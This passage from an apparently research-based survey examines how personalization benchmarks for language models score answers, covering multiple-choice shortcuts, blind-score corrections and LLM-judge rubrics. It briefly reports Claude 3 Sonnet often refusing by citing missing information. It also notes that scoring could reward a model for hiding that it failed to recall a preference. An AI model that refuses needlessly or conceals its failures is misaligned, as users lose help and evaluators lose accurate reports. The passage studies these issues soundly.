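Feng and colleagues instead settled disagreements by a fixed procedure, and acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists. In their results, people labelling blind matched only 86% of the ignore labels, so about one such label in seven is open to question, and a model that disagrees with it may be as reasonable as the annotators. OP-Bench's annotators imagined themselves in the user's place, which is closer to the right question, but all the benchmark's items are in English, and Hu and colleagues warn that norms may differ elsewhere.

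Who should decide whether to set a preference aside depends on why it might not apply. If the preference conflicts with the facts, the response should follow the evidence. If it affects someone else, as with the shared bowl of noodles, that person's interests count too. But if the only risk is that the user will look foolish, the user has a strong claim to decide. One model tested on BenchPreS signed a letter to an insurance agent "Rambo", the nickname its user preferred. The annotators called this a mistake, and it probably was, but the user may have known the agent well enough to sign that way.

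Benchmark builders could keep the disputed items in a separate set and publish how the annotators split. They could also add a version of each item in which the user says whether the preference applies, for example by writing "keep it playful, she knows me". A model that still writes a stiff letter has clearly made a mistake.

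## Multiple-choice and true-or-false items

Scoring classification items takes few resources, and the same choice always gets the same score, because a program only compares the model's choice with an answer key. But the items give the model a short list that includes a suitable answer, which real users don't provide.

RealPref's question about where to stay in Japan, for the user who prefers traditional inns, has four options: a sleek Tokyo hotel, a ryokan in Kyoto, a capsule hotel, and a Western-style hotel with a rooftop bar. To answer well in free text, a model must identify the user's tastes as relevant and then come up with a ryokan. The multiple-choice options already show that the answer depends on the type of accommodation. They also contain words that a model can match to earlier turns, as Guo and colleagues note.

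PrefEval gives the model even more help, because the user asks it to select the option that fits their preference, which works like a reminder. Classification items therefore test whether a model can recognize a fitting answer, but provide little evidence of whether it would use the preference unprompted.

### What the wrong options contain

In PrefEval, all three wrong options conflict with the user's preference, so every wrong choice is a violation. In PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues make all four options reasonable but tailor only one to the user, so a wrong choice may be a generic answer that many users would accept.

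Some wrong replies in the first PersonaMem match a preference the user no longer holds, so a model that remembers only the old preference can score worse than one that guesses. On questions about the user's latest preference, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose correctly 9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing outdated replies may partly explain this result. The answer key is also imperfect, since three annotators who checked 90 items for Jiang and colleagues judged the keyed reply to be the best response in 90% of cases.

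For some models, the same researchers also used a scoring method in which the model never sees the options side by side. A program gives the model the history $h$, the query $q$ and one pre-written reply $r$ of $n$ tokens, and records how probable the model finds each token. The reply's score is the average log-probability:

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid h, q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

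The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $n$ stops long replies from losing just because they are long. For example, a 10-token reply averaging −1.5 per token has a total of −15, and a 30-token reply averaging −1.2 has a total of −36. The 30-token reply wins because its average is higher, even though its total is lower.

This method prevents the model from comparing options, but the probabilities depend on wording as well as content, so a reply can get the highest probability because it sounds like something the model would write. Guo and colleagues add that the method is still a multiple-choice test, since the model doesn't write a reply, and that developers of proprietary models don't release the probabilities it requires.

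### The odd one out

The RealPref user who prefers community dancing to gym routines asks for ways to stay active. The options are:

- local community dance events, whenever the user feels like it
- group fitness classes at a gym several nights a week
- a structured home workout program with daily routines
- a weightlifting schedule

The dance events are the only one of the four options that isn't a structured workout, so a model can pick them by contrast, without access to the history.

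Guo and colleagues explain that dislikes make this pattern unavoidable. If a user dislikes routine workouts, every wrong option must include one and the right option must not, so the wrong options share a visible feature. Changing the details doesn't help, because a swimming timetable or a running plan is still a routine.

Likes cause less trouble. If a user loves street food, the wrong options could be a tasting menu, a sushi bar and a cooking class, which have little in common except that they aren't street food. But the Japan item, which tests a relative preference, has the same problem as items about dislikes, since it offers three modern hotels and one traditional inn. When all the wrong options fail for the same reason, the right one may stand out.

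PrefEval is especially vulnerable to guessing based on the contrast between right and wrong options, because its three wrong options all conflict with the same preference and many of its preferences are dislikes. In PersonaMem-v2, the wrong options can differ from the right one in different ways, which should make the contrast harder to spot.

### The blind test

In RealPref's blind test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.3% of the four-option items correctly, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. The generation prompt's instruction to make these items impossible to answer by common sense alone evidently wasn't enough.

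The model scored 54.6% on true-or-false items made from the same queries and options, where guessing would score 50%. Most of its advantage on the four-option items must therefore have come from comparing the options.

Four-option items normally have a lower floor than true-or-false items, because random guessing should score 25% instead of 50%. They lose this advantage in RealPref, where the blind scores for the two formats are nearly equal.

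Zhao and colleagues present PrefEval's multiple-choice results for six models and five methods without a blind score for comparison. The results are consistent with a high blind score. With 16,000 to 84,000 tokens of history and no reminder, the two Claude 3 models scored between 41% and 58%, with little further decline as the history grew. Scores could level off like this if many items can be guessed without seeing the preference, or if a model still finds the preference about a third of the time and otherwise guesses at random.

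At 84,000 tokens, self-critique lowered the two models' scores from 53% and 46% to 37% and 28%. Zhao and colleagues observed that models which failed to retrieve the preference tended to invent one and switch to a random different option. If the original choices on those items had been right only 25% of the time, random switching would not have changed the expected score, because $(1 - 0.25)/3 = 0.25$. The original choices were apparently better than chance, even though the models couldn't retrieve the preference when asked to check it. The models may have used cues in the options, or used the preference and then failed to find it again.

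### Correcting for the blind score

A simple correction estimates how much of a score comes from the history. Suppose a model knows the preference in a share $k$ of items and always answers those correctly. On the rest, it guesses correctly at a rate $g$. Its score $s$ is then

$$s = k + (1 - k)g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

Researchers who correct only for chance set $g$ to 25% for four-option items. The table compares this with setting $g$ to RealPref's blind score of 56.3%. All figures are percentages, and the 70% and 90% scores are hypothetical.

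| Score | Corrected for chance | Corrected for the blind score |
|---|---|---|
| 56.3 | 42 | 0 |
| 70 | 60 | 31 |
| 90 | 87 | 77 |

After correction for chance, the model in the top row appears to have learned 42% of the preferences, although it was shown none of them. This error shrinks as scores rise, so it inflates the scores of weak models most and understates the gap between weak and strong models.

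Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's results on RealPref's Easy Test allow a rough check of the formula. When users hinted at preferences through style, the model scored 97.2% on four-option items and 96.9% on true-or-false items. Correcting for its blind scores lowers these to 93.6% and 93.2%. When users revealed preferences over several sessions, the corrected scores are 90.6% and 89.4%. The two kinds of item should agree if they measure the same knowledge, and with this correction they agree to within about a point. Correcting for chance instead leaves gaps of 2.5 and 4 points.

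Correcting a model's score requires that model's own blind score. GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% on a sample of RealPref's true-or-false items with the ordinary history. Correcting this with Gemini's blind score of 54.6% gives 59%, but if GPT-5 mini's own blind score were 65%, the corrected score would be 47%.

The formula also assumes that when a model misses the preference, it guesses as well as it would with no history. The first PersonaMem breaks this assumption, because its history can lead a model towards an outdated reply. Jiang and colleagues removed PersonaMem questions that a model could answer without any context, but they gave the tested models the user's name, age, gender, race and occupation along with the history. A blind test should include those details, since a model can guess from them.

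### Shortcuts in other multiple-choice tests

The problem is common outside personalization. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. On held-out items, it scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge with four options per question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a successor with up to ten options, where guessing would score about 10%.

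GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make shortcuts worse. This is a concern for preference benchmarks because their builders rely heavily on language models to write answer options.

Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro with the question hidden. A blind test like RealPref's, which only prompts a model, can therefore miss cues that a model could learn to use. This matters most when developers train on the same kind of items they test on. But a model that could exploit a shortcut doesn't necessarily do so when it sees the whole question.

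The legal exam study *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that removing guessable items protects mainly against the model that did the filtering. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of 11,990 items eight times with the question hidden and the options in random orders. The filter rejected items that Haiku got right at least five times, which would happen by chance for 2.7% of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro still guessed 49.3% of the remaining items correctly, nearly as many as GPT-5.6 did.

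Most of the eighteen other models tested did little better than their habits of favoring certain positions would predict. If a model picks position $j$ with frequency $q_j$, and the right answer is there with frequency $a_j$, the habit alone earns

$$\sum_j q_j a_j$$

Llama 3.1 8B chose option A for 92% of the items. A was correct for 29% of them, so the model scored about 29%, which is above chance, even though its choices hardly depended on the content of the options. Shuffling the options fixes this problem, but an option about dance events would still stand out from three about workouts.

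The study also found that the form of the options affects leakage. There was no leak in a second legal exam, where options such as "i and iii" referred to statements in the question. Preference items can't easily use this format, because their options have to describe something the user might do or buy.

### Remedies and their costs

**True-or-false items** prevent direct comparison between options, but a model may tend to answer yes. Guo and colleagues include one suitable and one unsuitable option for each query, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. This balance doesn't reveal a milder tendency. Suppose one model answers yes to 95% of suitable options and 45% of unsuitable ones, while another answers yes to 75% and 25%. Both score 75%, but the first accepts almost twice as many unsuitable options. Guo and colleagues publish only the overall accuracy, so their results don't show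 how large this tendency is. Publishing both rates would show it without further testing.

Having a model judge options one at a time also tests whether it can recognize a correct answer rather than write one. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems and measured how well several grading methods agreed with a check of its free-text answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.43 when the model judged each option separately and had to get all of them right.

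**Wrong options that suit other users** address the odd-one-out problem more directly. Item writers could give the same query and four options to four users, each with a different right answer. For the gym query, one user would want spontaneity, another a class with an instructor, a third a program to follow at home, and a fourth to lift heavier weights. A blind model can't tell the users apart. If it chooses option $j$ with probability $q_j$, its average score is

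$$\frac{q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

This holds for any model, so it will still hold for newer models that are better at spotting patterns. But a model could still score higher on a blind test that kept each user's age or job. The items are also harder to write, because each preference has to rule out the other three options. A dislike of weightlifting, for example, rules out only one. The design therefore favors strong positive preferences, and testing what a user wants to avoid would take several dislikes per user.

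**A "cannot be determined" option** gives models an answer to choose when they have no evidence. Models could learn to ignore this option if it were never correct, so researchers would need versions of some items with the preference removed from the history.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested a similar option, "none of these", on reading-comprehension questions after removing the correct answer from some of them. When the option was not printed but the model was allowed to answer "none", Qwen3-32B still chose an answer for 99% of the unanswerable questions. Printing the option cut this to 52%, but the model then wrongly declined 11% of the answerable questions, up from zero. Ten of the eleven models wrongly declined more often when the option was printed. The extra option changes the behavior that researchers want to measure.

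**Answer pooling**, which Eltahir and colleagues propose, makes it harder to succeed by elimination. It combines the options for several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list, and the model assigns each question a different option. With $N$ questions and $M$ options, the chance of guessing every answer is

$$\frac{(M - N)!}{M!}$$

Pooling the options from five four-option questions lowers the chance of guessing all five answers correctly from one in 1,024 to about one in 1.9 million. On the reading questions, pooling lowered accuracy from 70% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 96% to 92% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that the weaker model's score had depended more on eliminating implausible options.

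Pooling would be awkward for preferences. If the questions cover different topics, the model can tell hotel options from restaurant options without knowing the user. Eltahir and colleagues saw this effect when they filled the pool with unrelated options, and accuracy returned to at least its multiple-choice level. If all the questions concern one user's gluten intolerance, the right answers are the gluten-free options, which may stand out as a group, and some would suit more than one question. Pooling also doesn't replace a blind test. When the researchers removed the passages, images or videos, models on three of four benchmarks lost a smaller share of their accuracy with pooling than with separate items.

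**Answer matching** removes the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that matching agreed with the correct grades at 0.97, even when a small model did the matching. Choosing the most probable option, much as in the first PersonaMem, reached only 0.07. Matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer answers when they were given options.

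But matching works only if a question has one correct answer, however it is worded. Chandak and colleagues reviewed questions from two existing benchmarks and had to drop more than half, often because the questions were too vague without their options. The New Orleans query has no single answer, but researchers could ask the model what the user thinks of jazz and match its reply to the recorded preference. This would test memory and inference without offering any options, but the question would still reveal which preference to look for.

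## Grading a free-text answer

No answer key can list every New Orleans itinerary that would suit a user who dislikes jazz, so researchers write rules for what counts as adherence and have an LLM judge apply them. The rules differ between benchmarks, so an answer that passes PrefEval can get the lowest score on one of RealPref's scales.

### Why word overlap fails

Older automatic measures compare an answer with a reference answer written in advance. ROUGE, the measure LaMP uses for texts, mainly counts how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how much of the answer's wording appears in the reference. The simplest form of ROUGE counts single words:

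$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{words of the reference that also appear in the answer}}{\text{all words of the reference}}$$

Suppose the reference is "Skip the jazz clubs and take a swamp tour."

| Answer | Respects the preference? | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the swamp tour and take in the jazz clubs. | no | 8/9 = 89% |
| Walk through the Garden District and visit an aquarium. | yes | 2/9 = 22% |

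Counting longer phrases, as BLEU also does, doesn't help. Five of the bad answer's nine two-word sequences occur in the reference, and none of the good answer's do.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words, so it can match a bayou cruise to a swamp tour. But it still needs a reference, and a good itinerary with different activities would score poorly. Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) add in *PREF* that such measures reflect what makes an answer good in general, not what makes it good for a particular user. Overlap is an incomplete measure even when the user wrote the reference. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) tests personalized writing on LaMP and adds a GPT-5 judge because ROUGE only partly captures a user's tone, preferences and writing habits.

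### PrefEval's four checks

Zhao and colleagues use Claude 3 Sonnet to run four separate checks on each answer, with different instructions and information for each check.

| Check | What the judge sees | When it answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer violate the preference? | preference, query, answer | a recommendation contradicts the preference without acknowledgment or explanation |
| Does it acknowledge a preference? | query, answer | it states or assumes some preference of the user's, whether right or wrong |
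| Does it misstate the preference? | preference, quotation from the answer | the quotation differs in meaning from the real preference |
| Does it help? | query, answer | it gives specific, relevant suggestions without apologizing or claiming to be unable to answer |

In the second check, the judge has to copy out the sentence that names a preference, and the third check uses that quotation. "Based on our previous conversation, I recommend..." doesn't count as an acknowledgment because it doesn't name a preference.

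A program then combines the four verdicts into error types, and an answer passes if it has no error.

| Error type | Verdicts that produce it |
|---|---|
| Preference-unaware violation | helpful, but breaks the preference and mentions none |
| Preference hallucination violation | helpful, but breaks the preference and names a wrong one |
| Inconsistency violation | helpful, but breaks the preference after naming it correctly |
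| Unhelpful response | doesn't break the preference but doesn't help either, whether or not it mentions one |

Misstating a preference affects how a violation is classified but doesn't count as an error by itself. For example, a model that writes "since you love the blues" to the user who dislikes jazz still passes if it then suggests a swamp tour.

The table also has no row for an answer that both violates the preference and is unhelpful, such as an apology for remembering nothing followed by a list of jazz clubs. Under a literal reading of the rules, that answer contains no error, but anyone who rebuilds the scoring from the paper should count it as a failure.

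Researchers still use this scheme. *From Volume to Value* (2026) adopts the four error types to test memory on personal devices, and *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reuses PrefEval's judge prompts.

### What the error types revealed about prompting

Zhao and colleagues used the error types to find out why 2024 models failed. When a bare query came ten turns after the preference, most errors were preference-unaware violations, in which the model gave a generic answer without mentioning the user's preference.

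Prompting methods made these errors less common, but others appeared. Some answers stated the right preference and then violated it, while others invented a preference. Claude 3 Sonnet's responses were often refusals that cited a lack of information about the user's preferences. Invented preferences and unhelpful answers became more common as conversations grew longer. Retrieval reduced invented preferences, presumably because the prompt then included the user's actual words.

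These results describe the mix of errors, which can be misleading when there are few errors. With a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet failed only about 1% of items at ten turns. It failed 21% with a chain-of-thought prompt containing five worked examples of reasoning from a preference to an answer, so the mix of errors is more informative in that case.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the label "preference-unaware", because the judge checks only whether the answer mentions a preference, and a model may take one into account without mentioning it. A reminder that leads models to mention preferences more often would therefore reduce "unaware" violations even if the recommendations did not improve. The overall pass rate doesn't have this problem, because a compliant answer passes whether or not it mentions the preference.

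### RealPref's three scales

Guo and colleagues wanted finer distinctions than pass and fail. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the preference, the query, the answer and the rubric for one scale, and returns a score from 1 to 5 with a short reason. The table summarizes the three rubrics and shows the version of the alignment rubric used for dislikes.

| Score | Awareness | Alignment | Quality |
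|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no sign of the preference | suggests only what the user dislikes | off topic |
| 2 | mentions it incompletely or wrongly | includes what the user dislikes among other things | no useful advice, such as an apology or only a question |
| 3 | states it correctly in an otherwise generic answer | no example for dislikes | vague advice, or some good suggestions with an apology |
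| 4 | states it correctly and builds it into the answer | leaves out what the user dislikes | specific and useful, with no apology |
| 5 | keeps the whole answer centered on it | also centers on the preference, with tailored explanations | detailed, with several helpful ideas |

Every awareness score above 1 requires the answer to mention the preference.

### One query under both schemes

Suppose four models answer the New Orleans question from the user who dislikes jazz.

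| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Silent | "Take a swamp tour, walk through the Garden District and visit the aquarium." |
| Contradictory | "Since you don't like jazz, here are my top picks: an evening at Preservation Hall, a swamp tour and the aquarium." |
| Cautious | "Since you don't like jazz, start with a swamp tour and the aquarium. Frenchmen Street is good for live music, but many of its clubs play jazz, so look for a funk or blues night." |
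| Apologetic | "I'm sorry, but I don't remember your preferences. Could you tell me what you enjoy?" |

Applying the published criteria gives roughly these grades, though a real judge might differ by a point here and there.

| Answer | PrefEval | Awareness | Alignment | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | pass | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Contradictory | fail: inconsistency violation | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cautious | pass | 4 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
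| Apologetic | fail: unhelpful response | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The schemes differ most in how they score the silent answer. It passes in PrefEval, but RealPref gives it the same awareness score as the apologetic answer. Averaging RealPref's three scales would give both the silent and contradictory answers 3.0, although the silent one respects the preference and the contradictory one recommends a jazz venue. The three scores are therefore more useful separately, and Guo and colleagues mostly analyze them that way.

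The alignment score is not enough without the quality score. The apologetic answer gets 4 for alignment because it contains no jazz, but it contains no suggestions either. A simple rule is to count an answer as adherent if its RealPref scores for alignment and quality are both at least 4. On these four answers, that rule agrees with PrefEval except perhaps on the cautious one.

The cautious answer is hard to score because RealPref's rubric doesn't cover warnings. A judge who treats Frenchmen Street as a jazz suggestion would give the answer 2 for alignment, while one who focuses on the funk night would give it 4. In PrefEval, the warning and the advice on avoiding jazz are enough for the answer to pass.

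### Choices within the rubrics

PrefEval allows an answer to include options that conflict with the user's preference, which is sensible in a city like New Orleans, where much of the nightlife involves jazz. But the answer only has to acknowledge the preference and give a reason for the conflicting option, without offering a way to avoid the conflict, so "I know you don't like jazz, but Preservation Hall is too historic to miss" can pass. Some users would find this useful, and others would feel that the model had ignored them.

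PrefEval's instructions to the judge don't cover an answer that acknowledges the preference but then contradicts it without explanation. Under the instructions, a contradictory answer is a violation if it has neither reasoning nor acknowledgment, and acceptable if it has both an acknowledgment and an explanation. Claude 3 Sonnet must have counted some answers with an acknowledgment but no explanation as violations, since PrefEval's results include inconsistency errors. A judge that reads the instructions more literally could accept these answers, and the model being tested would then score higher.

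If an answer begins by saying that it can't follow the user's preferences and then gives good suggestions, PrefEval fails it as unhelpful, while RealPref gives it 3 for quality. PrefEval's stricter rule suits a memory test because the apology shows that the model didn't recall the preference, but it would be a worse training target. A model that can't recall the preference always fails if it says so, but can pass if it doesn't and happens to suggest something suitable, such as a swamp tour. Training on the score would therefore reward the model for not disclosing that it couldn't recall the preference.

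RealPref's top scores for awareness and alignment both require an answer centered on the preference, so the two scales partly measure the same thing. The requirement is also odd for dislikes, since an itinerary centered on a user's dislike of jazz would keep mentioning jazz.

### Is a mention evidence of use?

The awareness scale is based on the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that a model aware of a preference will mention it when using it. This assumption has some merit because a correct mention shows that the model found the preference, whereas an answer that doesn't mention it might have avoided jazz by luck.

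Luck matters less over a whole set of well-designed items. Suppose answers written without the preference respect it 10% of the time, and a model that never mentions preferences respects them 60% of the time. The correction used earlier for guessing on multiple-choice items gives

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.56$$

so the model apparently used the preference on about 56% of the items. Its average awareness score would still be 1.

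Models can also sound personal without knowing anything about the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told Qwen-3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. This raised its score from a judge of personalization to 1.78, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary answer. Both scores are very low. The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, though 0.81 falls below that range.

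Some prompting methods teach models to mention preferences. One worked answer in RealPref's chain-of-thought prompt opens with "Given your preference for boutique guesthouses with a personal touch", and PrefEval's examples have similar openings, such as "As a vegan". A model that copies this style will score higher on RealPref's awareness scale even if its suggestions don't improve, so a higher awareness score after such a prompt is weak evidence of better preference following. RealPref's comparison of Mem0 with ordinary retrieval reports only awareness, so it is also weak evidence of which method leads to better preference following.

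LLM judges may value personalization more than people do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that people judged personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely rated them better. They compared whole answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the judges' preference came from explicit mentions.

Other benchmarks distinguish between using a preference and mentioning it. *PrefDisco*'s rubric describes the answer that would suit each user. For someone who wants simple language, the top score requires plain terms without unnecessary jargon, but the answer doesn't have to say that it is using them. *LikeBench*, a 2025 benchmark of how likable users find an assistant, has a separate score for "callback", which means bringing back personal details in a way that feels attentive. An answer gets full marks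 only if the detail fits naturally and the assistant doesn't do this in every turn. This is closer to how people react to mentions, which can seem warm or tiresome. Jiang and colleagues count using a preference too explicitly as a form of over-personalization.

An answer's mention of the user's preference is better scored as a habit of style than as evidence of adherence. If the user has an allergy, though, a rubric could reasonably require the answer to mention it, to reassure them.

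### Rubrics made for one user

PrefEval and RealPref apply the same general criteria to every query. PREF, the method of Fu and colleagues, writes a new rubric for each query and user, and needs no reference answer. It has three steps:

1. A language model lists what any good answer to the query should cover, without seeing the preference. For New Orleans, the list might include accuracy, variety and practical details.
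2. The model reorders the list for this user and adds anything missing, such as "avoids jazz venues".
3. The model scores the answer against the personalized list.

The reasoning is that readers have limited attention, so an answer has to put what matters to them first. If they had unlimited patience, one exhaustive answer would suit everybody. Fu and colleagues also don't let a good fit with the user excuse a factual error, a safeguard PrefEval lacks.

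With GPT-4.1 Mini, the general list had about ten criteria per question, and the second step added fewer than one on average. About a quarter of the added criteria were exclusions, with words like "dislike" or "avoid", while none of the general criteria were. The second step helps grade adherence by adding these exclusions, since a judge with only the general list would have no reason to object to a jazz club.

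The evidence that PREF works is limited, because Fu and colleagues didn't test it on free-text answers. They had PREF score four ready-made answers to each of 200 PrefEval questions, with one answer in each set suiting the user. PREF scored that answer highest for 92% to 98% of the questions, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues' reminder results for three of the same models were 4 to 8 points lower, but the comparison isn't fair, since PREF receives the preference directly and PrefEval's models have to find it in a conversation.

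Ranking four answers is also easier than grading one. Llama 3 8B put the right answer first 92% of the time but sometimes gave high scores to wrong ones. Those high scores don't affect a ranking as long as the right answer scores higher. A judge of free text grades only one answer, so a generous score for a bad answer directly inflates the result.

The personalized list may add little for stronger models. When Fu and colleagues removed it, Llama 3 70B's accuracy hardly changed. PREF's published procedure also gives the scoring model the preference itself, which may be enough for a capable judge.

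Spohn and colleagues deal with judges' biases by a different route. They ask the judge narrow questions about style, such as how persuasive an answer is, and randomly decide which users want more of each style and which want less. The same idea could work for the jazz query. Let $J(y)$ be the amount of jazz the judge finds in answer $y$, and let $w$ be $+1$ for users who love jazz and $-1$ for users who dislike it, with equal numbers of each. If the model ignores the user, $w$ and $J(y)$ are independent, so the average score is

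$$E[w \cdot J(y)] = E[w] \cdot E[J(y)] = 0$$

This holds even if the judge overestimates the amount of jazz in every answer. A generic guidebook itinerary gains as much with users who love jazz as it loses with the others, and opening with "given your tastes" earns no credit unless the suggestions change too. However, the design requires preferences with a plausible opposite. It is poorly suited to testing whether an answer avoids peanuts, for example, because few travellers to Thailand insist on them in every dish.

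## Can anyone but the user judge the answer?

Researchers can ask an LLM judge whether an itinerary for the user who dislikes jazz satisfies the written preference, "I don't like jazz", or whether this particular user would be satisfied with it. An itinerary can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

| | User satisfied | User dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No jazz in the itinerary | enjoys the swamp tour | gets seasick on the swamp tour |
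| Jazz in the itinerary | has a wonderful night at Preservation Hall | leaves the jazz club early |

Anyone can check whether the itinerary follows the written preference, but only the user knows whether the trip was good, and everyone else has to predict it. A judge can agree with outside raters about whether the preference was followed and still predict the user's satisfaction badly.

Let $J$ be the judge's verdict on an answer, $C$ an outside rater's verdict on whether it meets the written preference, and $S$ whether the user is satisfied, each either yes or no. $J$ and $C$ can differ in how often they match $S$ only because of the answers on which they disagree with each other, so

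$$|P(J = S) - P(C = S)| \le P(J \ne C)$$

Suppose the judge agrees with the rater on 95% of answers, and the rater's verdicts match users' satisfaction on 70%. The judge then matches users' satisfaction on between 65% and 75% of answers. If the judge agreed with the rater on every answer, it would match users' satisfaction on exactly 70%. The 70% is invented, and checking a judge only against outside raters doesn't measure how often those raters match users' satisfaction.

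### Agreement about a written preference

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) checked a judge on URS Bench, a collection of real users' requests for advice, creative ideas and entertainment. Nine computer science graduate students made 419 comparisons. In each, they saw a request, a user profile and two answers, and picked the more personalized and useful answer. The judge agreed with the students' majority in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80.

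Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two graders who give each verdict as often as the real ones do, but at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. When graders choose between two answers and pick each about half the time, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is about 0.5, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of about $(0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

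The same 90% agreement can be worthless when most answers get the same verdict. Two graders who each fail 95% of answers at random will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, so 90% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. Several models failed more than 90% of PrefEval's restaurant items with the bare query, so a judge that failed every answer would look accurate there unless researchers corrected for chance.

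Zhao and colleagues compared PrefEval's judge with human labels on 100 evaluations for each form of preference. Agreement on single checks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. Two of these checks, for violations and helpfulness, determine whether an answer passes. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 74% to 96% of answers. A mistaken check doesn't always change the verdict, so agreement on passes and failures is probably a little higher.

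Guo and colleagues compared the judge's scores with a human's on 20 RealPref items and report a correlation of 0.878 and a kappa of 0.77. If each item counts as one independent pair of scores, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.71 and 0.95. The judge may well be good, but 20 items are too few to show whether it can detect the modest differences between RealPref's forms of preference.

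*Personalized RewardBench* has by far the largest check of an LLM judge against human annotators. Given the user's rubric, the judge preferred the same answer as the annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Most of the rest were ties, and the judge picked the opposite answer in only nine.

These pairs were easy to tell apart, however. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's rubric and the other to avoid it. Annotators, who also had the rubric, rated how well each answer met it. Answers written to meet the rubric averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5. Annotators never preferred an answer written to avoid the rubric. The researchers regenerated answers that annotators found unsatisfactory, until a final checker approved every pair. The 97.5% therefore shows that the judge can separate clear successes from clear failures. It is much weaker evidence that the judge can assess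 an answer that mostly meets the rubric, such as an itinerary with nine good suggestions and one bad one.

Even on these pairs, the judge was more lenient than people. On scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, annotators gave the answers written to avoid the rubric an average of 0.12, while the judge gave them 0.39. As with PREF, leniency rarely changes which answer wins but inflates the scores of answers graded one at a time. Similarly, when Li and colleagues replaced their judge with one from another model family, the two judges ranked the tested models almost identically, but their scores differed by about one point out of ten. Scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable, even when their rankings agree.

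None of these four checks could have measured satisfaction. The users in PrefEval and RealPref are invented. *Personalized RewardBench* takes its rubrics from real people's descriptions of what they needed, but those people didn't rate the answers. In the URS Bench study, the requests came from one group of people and the profiles came from another group's social media posts, so there was no single user for an answer to satisfy.

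### Predicting whether the user is satisfied

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave language models a description of a person and asked them to judge what that person would prefer. The models' judgments agreed poorly and inconsistently with the preferences people had actually expressed.

They addressed this by having the judge output a certainty rating. Overall, the judge then did about as well as outside people given the same task, and it did better than they did on the cases where it was most certain. This suggests that part of the problem is that the descriptions often contain too little for anyone to work out the person's preference.

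Using only the cases where the judge is certain could exclude the users for whom personalization matters most, because a judge is likely to be most certain about people with typical preferences. A benchmark that lets its judge abstain should report how often it abstains and for which kinds of preference.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared LLM judges' verdicts with those of people using a real system. Such tests are rare. Of 31 personalization papers they reviewed from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, 17 used LLM judges and only two ran studies with real end users.

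MyScholarQA helps researchers survey the scientific literature. It infers a profile from papers the researcher has chosen, proposes ways to tailor a report to that profile, and writes the report. Its developers first evaluated it with synthetic users and LLM judges, and it did well. Then 21 computer science researchers used it for 90 minutes each, with their own questions. They were satisfied with 73% of what they rated.

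The other 27% contained nine common problems that the automatic measures had missed. For example, some profiles treated a detail from one paper as true of all the researcher's work, some proposals would have narrowed the report too much, and some passages were too vague to be useful.

Balepur and colleagues then checked whether LLM judges could have predicted these complaints. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one picked at random and one for its similar style. Four judges saw the same material as the user, along with a definition of the problem and six worked examples. None did significantly better than always answering "liked", which is right two thirds of the time.

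This is a poor result, but it doesn't show that the judges' verdicts were worthless. Suppose a judge recognizes 60% of the disliked outputs and 70% of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{0.60 + 2 \times 0.70}{3} \approx 0.67$$

which is no better than always answering "liked", although the judge does tend to favor what the user favored. The researchers had also made the test harder than ordinary use by including liked outputs that resembled the disliked ones. They acknowledge that another prompt, or a judge trained on more data, might do better.

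In another comparison from the same project, LLM judges given a synthetic user's profile chose personalized proposals over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. Five real users who tried an early version of the system liked both kinds about equally, at around 60%. The sample was small, and the system changed between the two tests. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the judges checked whether a proposal matched the profile, while the users decided whether they wanted it.

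### When the outsiders are people

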